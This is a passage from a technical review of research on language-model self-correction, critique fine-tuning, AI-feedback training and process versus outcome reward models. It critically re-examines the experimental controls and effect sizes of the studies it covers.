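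Their main table lists five experiments in which prompting alone appeared to produce self-correction. They flag four. RCI and Reflexion's question-answering experiment used oracle information, while Self-Refine and the revision stage of Anthropic's Constitutional AI, in which a model rewrites its own harmful responses, had weak first prompts. The remaining experiment asked for lists, such as politicians born in New York, which a model can check one item at a time.

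Some of the weak prompts contradicted the scoring criteria rather than just omitting them. For a dialogue task, Self-Refine's first prompt asked for a response that was "not interesting" and "not very engaging", but the feedback stage then scored responses on how interesting and engaging they were.

The same table lists 11 more experiments with positive results, which used external tools or fine-tuned models. In two of them, the correction stage had a resource the first attempt lacked, web search in one and stronger fine-tuning in the other. That brings the total to six flawed experiments out of 16. Another three used one model to correct a different one, so they can't show whether a model corrects itself. Of the seven that remain, six relied on tools or fine-tuning.

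These counts support the narrow claim that most of the best-known evidence for self-correction by prompting alone came from unfair comparisons. They don't give a rate for the field, because Kamoi and colleagues chose representative papers rather than sampling, and their survey mainly covers work up to May 2024. A flag shows that a flaw was present, but only a rerun like the one on constrained generation can measure how much of the gain it caused. Whether a prompt counts as weak also depends on the purpose. Constitutional AI used its revisions as training data, so it hardly matters there whether a better first prompt would have made them unnecessary.

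### What criticism adds at equal cost

Using a verifier to decide when to stop is realistic for some tasks, because software can often check a solution without knowing one in advance. In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) kept such a verifier the same while varying what GPT-4 learned about its mistakes. They gave it 100 problems of each of four kinds. The Game of 24 required combining four numbers to make 24, and graph colouring required giving connected points different colours. Blocksworld required a plan for rearranging blocks, and Mystery Blocksworld posed the same kind of problem with its vocabulary obscured.

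GPT-4 received up to 15 rounds of feedback, which indicated only that the answer was wrong, identified the first error, or listed every error. In the sampling condition, it received no feedback and answered the original prompt from scratch up to 15 or 25 times, and the verifier accepted any correct solution. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

| Task | One attempt | Self-critique | "Wrong" | First error | All errors | 15 samples | 25 samples |
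|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 3 | 36 | 38 | n/a | 28 | 42 |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 2 | 38 | 37 | 34 | 40 | 44 |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 55 | 60 | 87 | 83 | 68 | 72 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4 | 0 | 10 | 8 | 6 | 9 | 14 |

When GPT-4 verified its own answers, its score fell on three of the four tasks, partly because it rejected good solutions. In a separate test on graph colouring, it rejected 113 of 118 valid colourings. A reliable verifier raised the score on every task, but the content of the criticism made almost no difference on three of them, and repeated sampling did about as well.

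Stechly and colleagues conclude that the level of feedback mattered very little, but Blocksworld is a large exception. GPT-4 solved 27 more problems there when told the first error than when told only "wrong", and 15 more than it did with 25 fresh samples. In Mystery Blocksworld, the verifier's messages described the same sort of failure, an action whose preconditions did not hold, yet they gave GPT-4 no advantage over "wrong". In the terms of Xu and Zhao's theory, the messages may have carried similar information in both versions, but GPT-4 could use it only when the words were familiar.

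*Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson, Inala and colleagues, 2023) compared repairing failed programs with writing more programs from scratch. Both methods had the same tests to identify a correct program and the same total number of programs. On APPS, a collection of programming problems, GPT-4 did 1.05 times as well as the baseline when it wrote ten programs and repaired each once, and 0.97 times as well when it wrote two and tried ten repairs of each. Repair only roughly matched the baseline even though the model saw error messages that could include an input on which the program failed. The overall results were similar when the comparison counted tokens instead of programs.

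Debate between copies of a model, another form of criticism, also loses its apparent advantage when the number of responses is held equal. Huang and colleagues had three copies of GPT-3.5 answer GSM8K problems and then revise their answers after reading one another's responses. After two rounds of revision, and nine responses in total, accuracy was 83.0 per cent, up from 76.7 per cent for a single response. A majority vote over nine independent responses reached 88.2 per cent.

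Repair worked much better when the feedback came from a better critic. When GPT-4 wrote the explanations, GPT-3.5 outperformed both its own self-repair and the sampling baseline at every budget. Olausson and colleagues also recruited 16 people to explain what was wrong with 40 of GPT-4's failed programs. GPT-4's repairs passed the tests 33.3 per cent of the time with its own explanations and 52.6 per cent with the human ones. On the hardest problems, the figures were 3.7 and 14.7 per cent.

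The human explanations were more accurate than GPT-4's (7 of 80 looked plainly wrong, against 32 of 80) and somewhat more likely to suggest a large change of approach. Only 2 of the human explanations contained code or pseudocode beyond a single statement, so the people did not simply supply the solution. But a remark such as "frame the problem as min-cut instead of shortest-path" reveals the method without any code. The human advantage is therefore best described as extra task information, partly about where the program failed and partly about how to solve the problem.

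### The value of a right-or-wrong mark

*Reflection or Re-Generation?* (Tao, Friedland and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect of the simplest information an answer key can provide, which is whether an answer is correct. Five models answered 709 four-option questions about mathematical reasoning and then revised their answers. In the self-reflection condition they were given only their earlier answer, while in the oracle condition they were also told whether it was correct, but not what the correct answer was. Compared with self-reflection, the oracle condition raised accuracy by 7.4 points for GPT-4o, 6.5 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 5.9 for Llama 3.1 405B, 3.5 for Mistral Large and 1.1 for DeepSeek-R1.

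Using the entropy formula in the previous section, the mark provided about 0.72 bits of information per question for GPT-4o, whose first answers were 80 per cent correct, and 0.30 bits for DeepSeek-R1, whose first answers were 95 per cent correct. DeepSeek-R1 could also improve by only about five percentage points.

With the mark, the models kept between 97 and 99.9 per cent of their right answers, which accounted for much of the benefit. They were less successful at fixing wrong answers. Knowing that an answer is wrong eliminates one option in four, so a blind guess among the other three succeeds 33.3 per cent of the time. DeepSeek-R1 corrected 41.3 per cent of its wrong answers and Claude 37.2, while GPT-4o was at chance with 33.4. Mistral and Llama corrected only about 17 per cent. If Llama had kept its right answers and guessed blindly whenever it was wrong, it would have scored about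 85 per cent instead of 81.6. So for three of the five models, elimination is enough to explain all of the benefit from the mark.

Telling a model whether its answer is right or wrong helps only if the verdict is accurate. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) reports that a chemistry model, when told its answers were wrong whether or not they were, abandoned between 22 and 32 per cent of its correct answers and corrected only about 6 per cent of its wrong ones. The damage was greatest after preference optimisation. The paper's interpretation is that the model treated the verdict as an instruction to change its answer rather than as evidence.

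When models' first answers weren't marked, self-reflection was usually no better than answering the question again from scratch. Tao and colleagues compared the two for five models on three tasks, with ten runs each. Reflection was significantly worse in six of the 15 comparisons, including all five on rating film reviews, and eight showed no significant difference. In the remaining comparison, Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved significantly, from 53.0 to 54.8 per cent on questions about the order of events. This improvement appears in the paper's results table, but the text reports no significant improvements.

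These results may exaggerate the harm, because the second prompt attributed the earlier answer to another annotator and invited the model to agree or disagree. When a more neutral prompt was used on the film reviews, the models changed their answers much less often, and the loss was smaller but didn't disappear. An unfair prompt can evidently bias a study against self-correction as well as in its favour.

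Tao and colleagues argue that the models failed because a model can't reduce its uncertainty about the answer without outside information. But people in the same study had no answer key either, and they improved from 83.0 to 88.0 per cent on average on the mathematics questions. The study also asked participants to revise other people's answers, and reading those may account for some of the gain. If any of the gain came from a second look at their own work, a lack of outside information can't be the whole reason the models failed.

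### Newer reasoning models

Most of these experiments used models that did little reasoning before answering. Newer models reason at length and may check their work as they go, so the older results may not apply to them. Tao and colleagues repeated their mathematics test with two such models. A second pass changed GPT-5-mini's accuracy from 96.8 to 96.4 per cent and GPT-5.2's from 84.2 to 83.1 per cent.

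Revision is harder to justify when a model's first answers are mostly right. A model with 95 per cent first-answer accuracy must correct its wrong answers at 19 times the rate at which it spoils right ones to break even. In Zhang's example from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, Llama 3.1 70B corrected 35 per cent of its wrong answers and spoiled only 5.4 per cent of its right ones. Its accuracy still fell by 1.1 points because 89 per cent of its first answers had been right.

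Zhang's study is the broadest of these tests, with 29 open-weight models, including some trained for reasoning. Revision without new information lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 comparisons on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on a test of causal inference. Accuracy fell in 39 of the 82 comparisons overall, so it would be too strong to say that models can't correct themselves.

Some of the gains are nonetheless suspect. Llama 3.1 8B made the largest gain on GSM8K, from 17.4 to 43.0 per cent, but its first score was so low for school mathematics that something other than reasoning may have gone wrong. Other gains may come partly from extra computation. When Phi-4-reasoning-plus revised its GSM8K answers, it fixed 27 wrong answers and spoiled 31 right ones, but about half of its first attempts had hit a limit of 1,024 tokens, so the second pass also gave it more tokens for reasoning. If other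 reasoning models hit similar limits, the extra tokens could explain part of their gains, such as the 6.5 points that a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 gained on the same test.

*RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 1,000 problems from fields such as law, mathematics and the humanities. Each problem had a checklist of about ten yes-or-no requirements for a good response, usually drawn up from a reference answer. Over five turns of unguided revision, the scores of commercial reasoning models changed by −0.8 to +2.6 points. When feedback listed the requirements a response had failed to meet, most of the larger models scored above 90. Claude Opus 4.1 gained 79.7 points and reached 98.4.

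This contrast strongly suggests that the models could carry out corrections but didn't know what to correct. The feedback also openly stated the requirements on which the evaluator graded the response, which is the same problem as in the constrained-generation case. Measuring what revision itself contributed would require putting the checklist in the first prompt. Lee and colleagues also note that, although unguided revision generally gave poor results, Claude Sonnet 4 did improve its answers on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition.

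Reasoning models can also change course in the middle of a response. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) examined these shifts in Qwen 2.5 and Llama models trained with GRPO. The shifts occurred in about 6 per cent of responses and typically went with lower accuracy. However, prompting the models to reconsider when they were uncertain raised accuracy. This took extra computation but no answer key, because the models' own uncertainty determined when to revise.

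## Comparisons in which every signal comes from the same teacher

Feedback used in training usually comes from a second model, which brings in outside information and is often stronger than the model that wrote the demonstrations. If a student improves more from GPT-4's judgements than from GPT-3.5's answers, the only reason may be GPT-4's greater knowledge. Taking both signals from the same model removes this difference in knowledge.

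### Preferences against demonstrations

Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, found this mismatch in a common RLAIF recipe, which used demonstrations from GPT-3.5 and preference labels from GPT-4. They reproduced the recipe with about 46,000 prompts from ShareGPT, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. They trained each base model with SFT on GPT-3.5's answers to 10 per cent of the prompts, then with DPO on the other 90 per cent. SFT got the smaller share because Llama 7B gained little from more demonstrations. Each DPO pair contained one answer from the teacher and one from the student, and either GPT-4 or Claude chose the better one.

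They scored the students on AlpacaEval, in which a judge model compares a student's answers to 805 instructions with those of an older GPT-3 model. For most base models, AI feedback raised the win rate more than 10 points above that of SFT on GPT-3.5's answers. The exception was Llama 7B, which gained much less from GPT-4's feedback.

Sharma and colleagues then had the critic also write the demonstrations. On every base model, SFT alone on GPT-4's answers matched or beat the RLAIF recipe, which combined GPT-3.5's answers with GPT-4's feedback. The Claude version had the same result. When the critic's answers replaced GPT-3.5's in the RLAIF recipe, the preference stage added little or nothing to SFT. In the abstract, they attribute the gains from reinforcement learning "virtually entirely" to the weaker teacher, but in the conclusion they write only that the gains might be an artefact of the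 mismatch between teacher and critic.

The comparison uses the same teacher for both signals but doesn't equalise how much information the student receives. In the original recipe, GPT-4 only chose between two answers it hadn't written, which conveys at most one bit per prompt, or about 41,000 bits in all. At the 120 bits per solution assumed earlier, SFT on GPT-4's own answers would supply about 5.5 million bits, though much of that would be information about wording. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a better supervisor produced most of RLAIF's apparent advantage, but it doesn't establish that preferences are a worse way to learn from a given amount of information.

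To explain why imitation could do so well, Sharma and colleagues simulate a bandit problem, in which a learner picks one action from a fixed set and receives a reward. There are 100 actions. The teacher's choices centre on the 80th percentile of reward and the student's on about the 40th. SFT imitates 500,000 of the teacher's choices. RLAIF draws 500,000 pairs of the student's own choices, labels the better of each pair correctly, fits a reward function $r$ to the labels, and adopts the policy

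$$\pi(a) \propto \pi_s(a)\,\exp\big(r(a)/\beta\big),$$

where $\pi_s(a)$ is the original student's probability of choosing action $a$ and $\beta$ is 0.1. The exponential favours actions with a high estimated reward, but it multiplies the student's original probability, so an action the student almost never chose tends to remain rare. The estimate $r$ is also poor for such actions, because few labels cover them. RLAIF improved the student but left it well below the SFT policy. Lowering $\beta$ would favour high estimates more strongly, including those that are high by mistake. By the same argument, preferences could outperform imitation if the student sometimes produced responses better than the teacher's.

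The simulation fits the main experiment only loosely, because half of the responses in the real preference data came from the teacher. With GPT-4 as the teacher, a shortage of good responses can't explain why the preferences added so little. The base model may instead limit what any preference data can achieve. Sharma and colleagues tested this by swapping two students' preference data. Llama 7B scored 45.0 with pairs containing its own responses and 47.6 with Mistral 7B's. Mistral scored 71.1 with its own responses and 68.5 with Llama's. The gap between the two students was 23.5 points on either dataset, so the result depended far more on the base model than on whose responses it learned from.

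Two features of the design complicate the main result. The critic was also the evaluator and used the same prompt in both roles. This should have favoured RLAIF, which trained on the kind of judgement that the benchmark measures, but it may also have favoured SFT if GPT-4 and Claude give higher ratings to answers that resemble their own. Tuning was also uneven, with three learning rates tried for SFT and only one for DPO.

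Sharma and colleagues warn against applying the result to human feedback, where other studies have found clear gains from RLHF over SFT. People find it easier to compare answers than to write good ones, and those who write demonstrations in bulk may lack the time or knowledge to do it well. Their preferences can then convey standards that their demonstrations don't meet. For a language model, comparing may be the harder task, because judging two long answers can take more computation than writing one.

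### Critiques against demonstrations

Wang, Yue and Chen (2025), in *Critique Fine-Tuning*, train a student to reproduce GPT-4o's critique of a candidate answer, given the question and the answer. At test time, the student answers questions without writing a critique. The 50,000 questions and candidate answers come from WebInstruct, a dataset built with little quality control from educational websites. GPT-4o judged about 56 per cent of the answers correct.

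The comparison includes SFT on the original web answers and SFT on GPT-4o's own answers to the same questions. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks and how far critique training leads.

| Student | Untrained | SFT, web answers | SFT, GPT-4o's answers | GPT-4o's critiques | Lead over web answers | Lead over GPT-4o's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 37.8 | 35.1 | 50.4 | 57.1 | 22.0 | 6.7 |
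| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.4 | 20.2 | 36.8 | 48.6 | 28.4 | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 20.3 | 16.1 | 24.0 | 27.5 | 11.4 | 3.5 |

Using GPT-4o for both signals removes 70 per cent of the lead over the web answers for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 58 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B and 69 per cent for DeepSeek-Math-7B. Most of that lead therefore came from the better information GPT-4o supplied about the problems. Wang and colleagues make this comparison themselves, and their headline claim of a 4-to-10-point improvement uses the best SFT result for each student.

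Their tests on other datasets fit this reading. Critique training scored almost the same with questions from MetaMathQA (53.3) and NuminaMath (53.2), two sets of math problems. It beat SFT on the original solutions by 15.8 points with MetaMathQA and by 5.9 with NuminaMath, because NuminaMath's solutions were much better demonstrations.

Even the smaller leads in the table partly reflect harm done by SFT. Training on GPT-4o's answers left Qwen2.5-7B slightly worse than before, and lowered its GSM8K score from 85.4 to 77.4, while training on critiques raised it to 88.8. Demonstrations may have disrupted a problem-solving method that already worked, and critiques could do less damage because they train the student on a different task. If so, some of the apparent benefit of critiques comes from leaving existing abilities intact, which is closer to elicitation than to teaching.

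The best evidence for a real mechanism comes from critiques written by a weaker model. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 52.0 when trained on GPT-4o-mini's critiques and 50.4 when trained on GPT-4o's demonstrations. A simple information account would not predict that a weaker model's critiques would work at least as well as a stronger model's solutions.

The average lead is only 1.7 points, however. Critiques from GPT-4o-mini led by 10.7 points on Minerva-Math, a set of science and mathematics questions, and by 6.7 on AIME 2024, but trailed by 5.5 on GSM8K and 2.5 on OlympiadBench. AIME 2024 has only 30 questions, so the lead there amounts to two questions. Excluding it reduces the average lead to 0.7 points.

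The advantage of critique training held up better under two other controls. A model trained on critiques about as long as ordinary SFT answers still scored 55.2, so extra length doesn't explain the result. The candidate answer in the input is a more serious confound, since it gives the student a second worked attempt at every problem, often a correct one. When the student, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, wrote the candidate answers itself, it scored 55.1 after critique training. It can't have learned new facts from its own attempts, so most of the 6.7-point lead doesn't depend on outside solutions. The lead may still depend on GPT-4o's comments about what is wrong with those attempts, which a single correct demonstration doesn't contain.

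Wang and colleagues chose the best checkpoint by its score on MATH-500, which is part of one of the six benchmarks. They did this for every method, so it needn't favour critiques, but it makes small differences less reliable. In a manual check of 50 critiques, about a fifth contained errors.

It isn't clear what skill the critiques taught. The trained student didn't become good at correcting itself. At the same low sampling temperature, it scored 78.8 on MATH when it answered directly and 77.9 when it could criticise its answer and start again up to eight times. Adding demonstrations lowered the average over the six benchmarks, from 57.1 to 54.8 when Wang and colleagues mixed in 50,000 solutions from another dataset, AceMath, and to 51.6 when they trained on those solutions after the critiques.

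### The corrected solution without the mistake

A critique often contains a corrected solution, which on its own would be a demonstration. An, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Learning From Mistakes Makes LLM Better Reasoner*, separated critiques from demonstrations. They collected wrong solutions from several models and had GPT-4 identify the faulty step, explain the error and finish the problem correctly. They kept only corrections that reached the right answer. GPT-4 also wrote most of the ordinary demonstrations, so both kinds of text came mostly from the same teacher.

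On GSM8K, adding about 13,000 corrections to 32,000 demonstrations raised a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model from 81.4 to 83.5 per cent and a 13-billion-parameter one from 62.9 to 65.7. Because the students with corrections had seen more data, An and colleagues ran two controls for the number of examples. In one, the corrections replaced 13,000 demonstrations. In the other, the comparison student received the corrected solutions as ordinary demonstrations, without the mistakes or the explanations. Students trained with corrections still did better for four of the five base models, all except the smallest, Llama 2 7B.

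The second control is unusually direct, because both students are trained on the same corrected solutions. Corrections still use slightly more text, so An and colleagues sampled further demonstrations until both sets contained 5.8 million training tokens. The lead was then 1.4 points for the 70-billion-parameter model (83.5 against 82.1), about two-thirds of the original lead, and 1.5 points for the 13-billion-parameter model (65.7 against 64.2), just over half of the original.

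Any remaining difference could still come from task information, because an explanation of an error tells the student something about the problem that the corrected solution may leave unstated. An and colleagues removed one part of the corrections at a time. Removing either the explanation or the corrected solution lowered performance significantly, while removing the label for the faulty step lowered it less. The mistakes came from several models, including GPT-4, so any benefit did not require the student to work on its own errors.

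The leads are small for this test. One and a half points on GSM8K is about 20 of its 1,319 questions, and the reported scores come from the best of 20 checkpoints. But the corrections added at least something that repeated solutions to the same questions did not, since increasing the demonstrations to 6.8 million tokens raised the larger model's score only from 82.1 to 82.2.

### Six hundred critiques of one problem

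If critiques work mainly by adding task information, training on critiques of a single problem should do little for other problems. Wang, Nie and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Unleashing the Reasoning Potential of Pre-trained LLMs by Critique Fine-Tuning*, using a question about wind pressure on a sail. Ten open models wrote 100 candidate solutions, and seven proprietary models critiqued each one. Filtering left 600 critiques. The SFT comparison used 600 correct solutions to the same problem from the same seven models.

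The scores below are averages over six mathematics benchmarks. The last column gives results from an earlier study that used reinforcement learning on one problem.

| Student | Untrained | 600 solutions | 600 critiques | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 21.1 | 18.5 | 32.8 | 33.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 27.3 | 22.9 | 42.2 | 40.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 17.5 | 15.4 | 21.7 | 19.0 |
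| Qwen2.5-14B | 27.1 | 24.6 | 36.0 | n/a |

Training on critiques beat training on solutions by 19.3 points on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with the same teachers, problem and number of examples. But training on 600 solutions to one problem is a weak baseline, because it lowered every student's score. The untrained model is a more useful baseline. Critiques improved on its score by 14.9 points, or by 10.0 if that score is 32.2, as a separate and more thorough evaluation found.

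A single problem about sails can't contain the methods needed for olympiad questions, so the student must have had most of the relevant ability already. Training on critiques of four problems together gave a score of 40.1, lower than training on critiques of the sail problem alone. The other three problems gave scores between 36.3 and 38.7 when used individually, so the headline result is the best of four.

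The critiques may not even need to be correct. In an example of the training data printed in the paper, the candidate solution takes the cube root of 2,048 to be 12, when it is about 12.7. The critique approves this and claims to verify it by calculating 1,728 × 4 / 256 as 32, when the result is 27. The example illustrates a habit of checking each step, even though its arithmetic is wrong, but we can't tell from one example how many such errors survived the filter.

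Other tests also support elicitation. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on critiques of a single problem, taken in turn from each of three logic tasks. The untrained model scored 5.0 per cent on a task about ambiguous pronouns. Critiques of a problem from that task raised the score to 24.2 per cent, while critiques of a time-arithmetic problem raised it to 28.3 per cent. The time-arithmetic problem can hardly have supplied more relevant information. However, the untrained score was so low that part of the gain might come from learning to finish an answer in the required form.

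The gains were also much smaller for the Llama student (4.2 points) than for the Qwen students, and results were mixed for models that already reasoned well. Wang and colleagues note that Qwen's mathematics models can improve even from random rewards, so large gains on them are weak evidence that they learned anything new from a signal.

Elicitation still doesn't explain why critiques brought out the ability and solutions suppressed it. Part of the explanation is the variety of the candidate solutions. The score was 42.2 when they came from a mixture of ten models, but 37.6 or 38.7 when they all came from one, depending on the model. The critics were also instructed to give a correct solution whenever the candidate was wrong, so many critiques probably included a demonstration. The experiment therefore can't separate the value of criticism from the value of seeing many different attempts.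 It does show that two signals from the same teacher can lead to very different scores even when both contain almost no new information about the test problems.

### Learning to judge without the teacher's reasons

A student can also learn to criticise without copying anyone's critiques. In *LLaVA-Critic-R1*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen-2.5-VL-7B, a vision-language model, 40,000 questions about images, each with two responses and a label for the better one. The labels came from people or GPT-based judges. The researchers removed GPT's written reasons from the original data. For each pair, the student reasoned in its own words about which response was better. Training with GRPO rewarded it mainly for agreeing with the label, with a tenth of the reward for using the required format.

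The student became better at both judging answers and answering questions. Two of the 24 benchmarks in the reported average test judging, so including them overstates the transfer to answering questions. The table gives averages recomputed over the other 22.

| Training or prompt | Average on 22 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Untrained, direct answers | 53.4 |
| Untrained, asked to reason first | 53.7 |
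| Reinforcement learning on format only | 54.0 |
| SFT on GPT's written reasons and labels | 52.8 |
| Reinforcement learning on labels only | 56.4 |

The format-only control tests for a simple form of elicitation, where the student improves merely because it learns to reason before answering. This effect accounts for 0.6 of the 3.0-point gain. The labels must have contributed most of the rest, either by supplying information about what good answers look like or by making the student practise inspecting images closely. Wang and colleagues favour the second explanation because only the full version improved performance on perception tasks.

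The comparison with SFT is hard to explain by the amount of information in each signal. A label with three possible values, including a tie, carries at most 1.6 bits, and GPT's written reasons carry far more. Yet SFT on the same 40,000 comparisons with the reasons restored left the student below its starting point, and adding 73,000 critiques of individual responses did not clearly improve it either. Imitating a strong model's critiques therefore failed here, although it worked well for mathematics in *Critique Fine-Tuning*.

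The training objective changed along with the text, from imitation to reinforcement of the student's own reasoning. That change most likely explains the difference, because the richer data did worse. The comparison is therefore limited evidence about the written reasons, which might have helped under another training method. Reinforcement learning on the labels also improved students based on MiMo-VL and Llama 3.2 Vision.

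Another model trained from the same base on 70,000 questions with answers averaged 56.7 on the same 22 benchmarks, only 0.3 points higher than the model trained to judge. This is further evidence that a signal with little task information can produce a broad improvement. The two datasets covered different material, however, so the result doesn't show that preferences are generally as effective as correct answers.

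### A teacher's critiques against the student's own

If critiques help because the critic knows more than the student, a stronger critic should beat self-criticism. *Shockingly Simple Self-Retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL* (Light, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Qwen3.5-4B as a software agent. The agent tried to repair real programs, then wrote a short explanation of what went right or wrong. That explanation was the only training target, and the agent didn't see it during later attempts. In the comparison, another model, gpt-6-luna, wrote the critiques from the record of the attempt and the test results.

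The students then faced SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 repair tasks with automatic tests.

| Training | Tasks solved (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 44.2 |
| Critiques from gpt-6-luna | 46.0 |
| The student's own critiques and successful revisions | 46.8 |
| The student's own attempts, right or wrong | 47.0 |
| GRPO | 48.0 |
| The student's own explanations | 49.2 |

The student's own explanations raised the score by 5.0 points, and the teacher's critiques raised it by 1.8. Light and colleagues suggest that the critiques helped less because the teacher's text was too unlike the student's own. In a related test, the score fell to 47.4 when a frozen copy of the original student wrote the explanations while the trained student continued to make new attempts. The frozen copy had access to the same records, so a lack of outside information probably doesn't explain the drop.

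Training on self-written explanations also included the reasoning the student produced before its final paragraph, whereas training on the teacher's critiques included only the finished text. Part of the advantage of self-written explanations could therefore come from practice at reasoning. A single evaluation run on 500 tasks has a sampling error of about 2.2 points, so the order of the middle methods means little, and even the 3.2-point gap between the teacher's and the student's text needs replication.

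The study includes a useful check on elicitation. Training the student to reproduce its own attempts, with no critiques and no selection for correct ones, raised its score by 2.8 points, more than half the gain from self-written explanations. Removing the final test verdict from the explanations left the score unchanged at 49.2. The agent still had some outside information because it could run programs and see the results during an attempt, unlike the models in self-correction studies that had only their own answers to consider.

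Light and colleagues also argue that self-explanation can extend a model's abilities. They trained separate copies of the model on individual tasks that the original had failed in all 64 attempts. After 40 updates, success rates reached 1.75 per cent on one task and 3.29 per cent on another. But 64 failures don't establish that the original model couldn't solve a task. A model with a true success rate of 1.75 per cent would fail all 64 attempts about a third of the time, and one with a rate of 3.29 per cent would about 12 per cent of the time. The original model may therefore have already been able to solve both tasks occasionally, so training may not have needed to add a new ability.

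## One judge, several forms of label: process, outcome, rating and preference

A teacher that supplies both critiques and demonstrations can reveal more in one than in the other. Labels are easier to compare because each has only a few possible values, so the most information it can carry is easy to calculate. If one judge labels the same responses in several forms, the judge's knowledge and the responses stay fixed. Any difference in results should come from the form of the label, how much that form reveals, or how training uses it.

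### The first comparison of process and outcome supervision

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) trained a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K in two ways. For process supervision, the model imitated the human-written solutions in the dataset. For outcome supervision, it wrote its own solutions and trained on those that reached the right answer. With a majority vote over 96 samples, the share of wrong final answers was almost the same, 22.3 per cent after imitation and 23.5 per cent after outcome training. But among solutions with the right answer, 11.4 per cent contained a wrong step after imitation, compared with 19.8 per cent after outcome training.

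Imitating whole solutions is learning from demonstrations, so this comparison changed much more than the granularity of the labels. A human solution supplies hundreds of tokens of supervision per question, while a final answer supplies one to four.

The same study also includes a closer comparison, between two reward models used to choose among the imitation-trained model's 96 samples. The outcome reward model was trained to predict whether a sample would reach the right answer, and the process reward model whether the steps so far were correct. Final-answer error was 14.8 per cent with the outcome model and 14.1 per cent with the process model. The share of right answers with faulty reasoning was 4.4 per cent with the outcome model and 3.5 per cent with the process model.

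The two models differed in both data and judge, though. The outcome model learned from about 680,000 automatically checked samples. The process model started from the outcome model's weights and then learned from human marks on only 1,560 solutions. The human markers could see the reference solution, so their marks could draw on much more than a final answer. The process model had far fewer labels, each with more information, so the two models could nearly tie even if process labels are much better per solution.

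### One judge and identical solutions

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) returned to the question in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, using far more human feedback and a harder set of competition problems, MATH. A fixed model, the generator, wrote many solutions to each problem, and a reward model picked one. The score was the share of picks with the right final answer.

In their large experiment, people labelled 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions. A process reward model based on GPT-4 and trained on these labels picked a correct solution for 78.2 per cent of 500 held-out problems when it could choose from 1,860 solutions to each, clearly beating an outcome reward model. On 234 questions from newer science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions to each, the process model scored 72.9 per cent, the outcome model 63.8 and a majority vote 61.3. But the two reward models were trained on different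 solutions. For the process model, people labelled mostly convincing wrong solutions, while the outcome model was trained on 100 random solutions per problem, a training set about ten times as large.

Their small-scale experiment removes this difference. It used models pretrained with about 200 times less computation, and the large process reward model replaced the human labellers as judge. A small generator wrote between 1 and 200 solutions to each problem, and each solution received three kinds of label.

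| Label | Rule | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Process label from the judge | Marks steps as correct until one has more than a 20% chance of being wrong | Whether there is an error, and where the first one is |
| Outcome label from the judge | Marks the solution correct only if no step crosses that threshold | Whether there is an error |
| Final-answer check | Marks the solution correct if its answer matches the key | Whether the answer is right |

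Lightman and colleagues trained a series of reward models on each kind of label and used each model to select from 500 solutions per test problem. Process labels clearly beat both kinds of outcome label at every dataset size. The judge's outcome labels did noticeably better than final-answer checks.

The gap between the two kinds of outcome label comes from the quality of the judge, not the form of the label, since both give one mark per solution. An answer check accepts solutions in which two errors cancel, while the judge can reject them. Many studies compare step labels from a strong judge with a plain answer check, so part of the advantage they report probably also comes from the better judge. Lightman and colleagues consider the judge's outcome labels the more relevant baseline but leave the choice to the reader. That baseline is the right one for separating the effect of a label's form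 from the effect of the judge's knowledge, because only it holds the judge fixed.

They attribute the remaining gap to credit assignment. A reward model given only the information that a solution is wrong has to infer which step was at fault. This explanation is about task information, because the outcome label omits the position of the error. They also deliberately limited the advantage of process labels by labelling nothing after the first error. With this limit, process and outcome labels give the same information about a correct solution.

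The design may exaggerate the gap because the judge's outcome labels are based on its verdicts on individual steps. If it wrongly rejected 2 per cent of good steps, it would reject 18 per cent of correct ten-step solutions. Its outcome labels are therefore noisier than its step labels, and a judge that assessed whole solutions directly might give better outcome labels.

In the same study, process labels became about 2.6 times as data-efficient when a small reward model chose which solutions to label, selecting mainly wrong ones that it scored highly. The judge and the form of label did not change, so the gain came from the choice of solutions. Labels on such solutions are probably more informative because each one corrects a mistake that a reward model would otherwise make.

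### Where the first error is

In a ten-step solution, the first error can be at any of ten steps, or there may be none. A label that identifies which of these eleven cases holds carries at most $\log_2 11 \approx 3.5$ bits, while an outcome label carries at most one. The actual difference depends on how often the generator succeeds. If $p$ is the chance that a solution is entirely correct, and $R$ is the outcome label, the average information in the process label is

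$$H(R) + (1-p)\,H(\text{position} \mid \text{wrong}).$$

The second term is what the process label adds. The table assumes that the first error is equally likely to be at any step.

| Solutions that are correct | Outcome label | Position of first error, or none | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.47 bits | 3.46 bits | 7.4 |
| 50% | 1.00 bits | 2.66 bits | 2.7 |
| 90% | 0.47 bits | 0.80 bits | 1.7 |

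Even when the same judge labels the same solutions, process labels carry up to seven times as much information as outcome labels, and the advantage is largest on hard problems. Lightman and colleagues make the same point qualitatively. Most solutions to a hard problem contain an error somewhere, so learning that one more solution is wrong adds little information.

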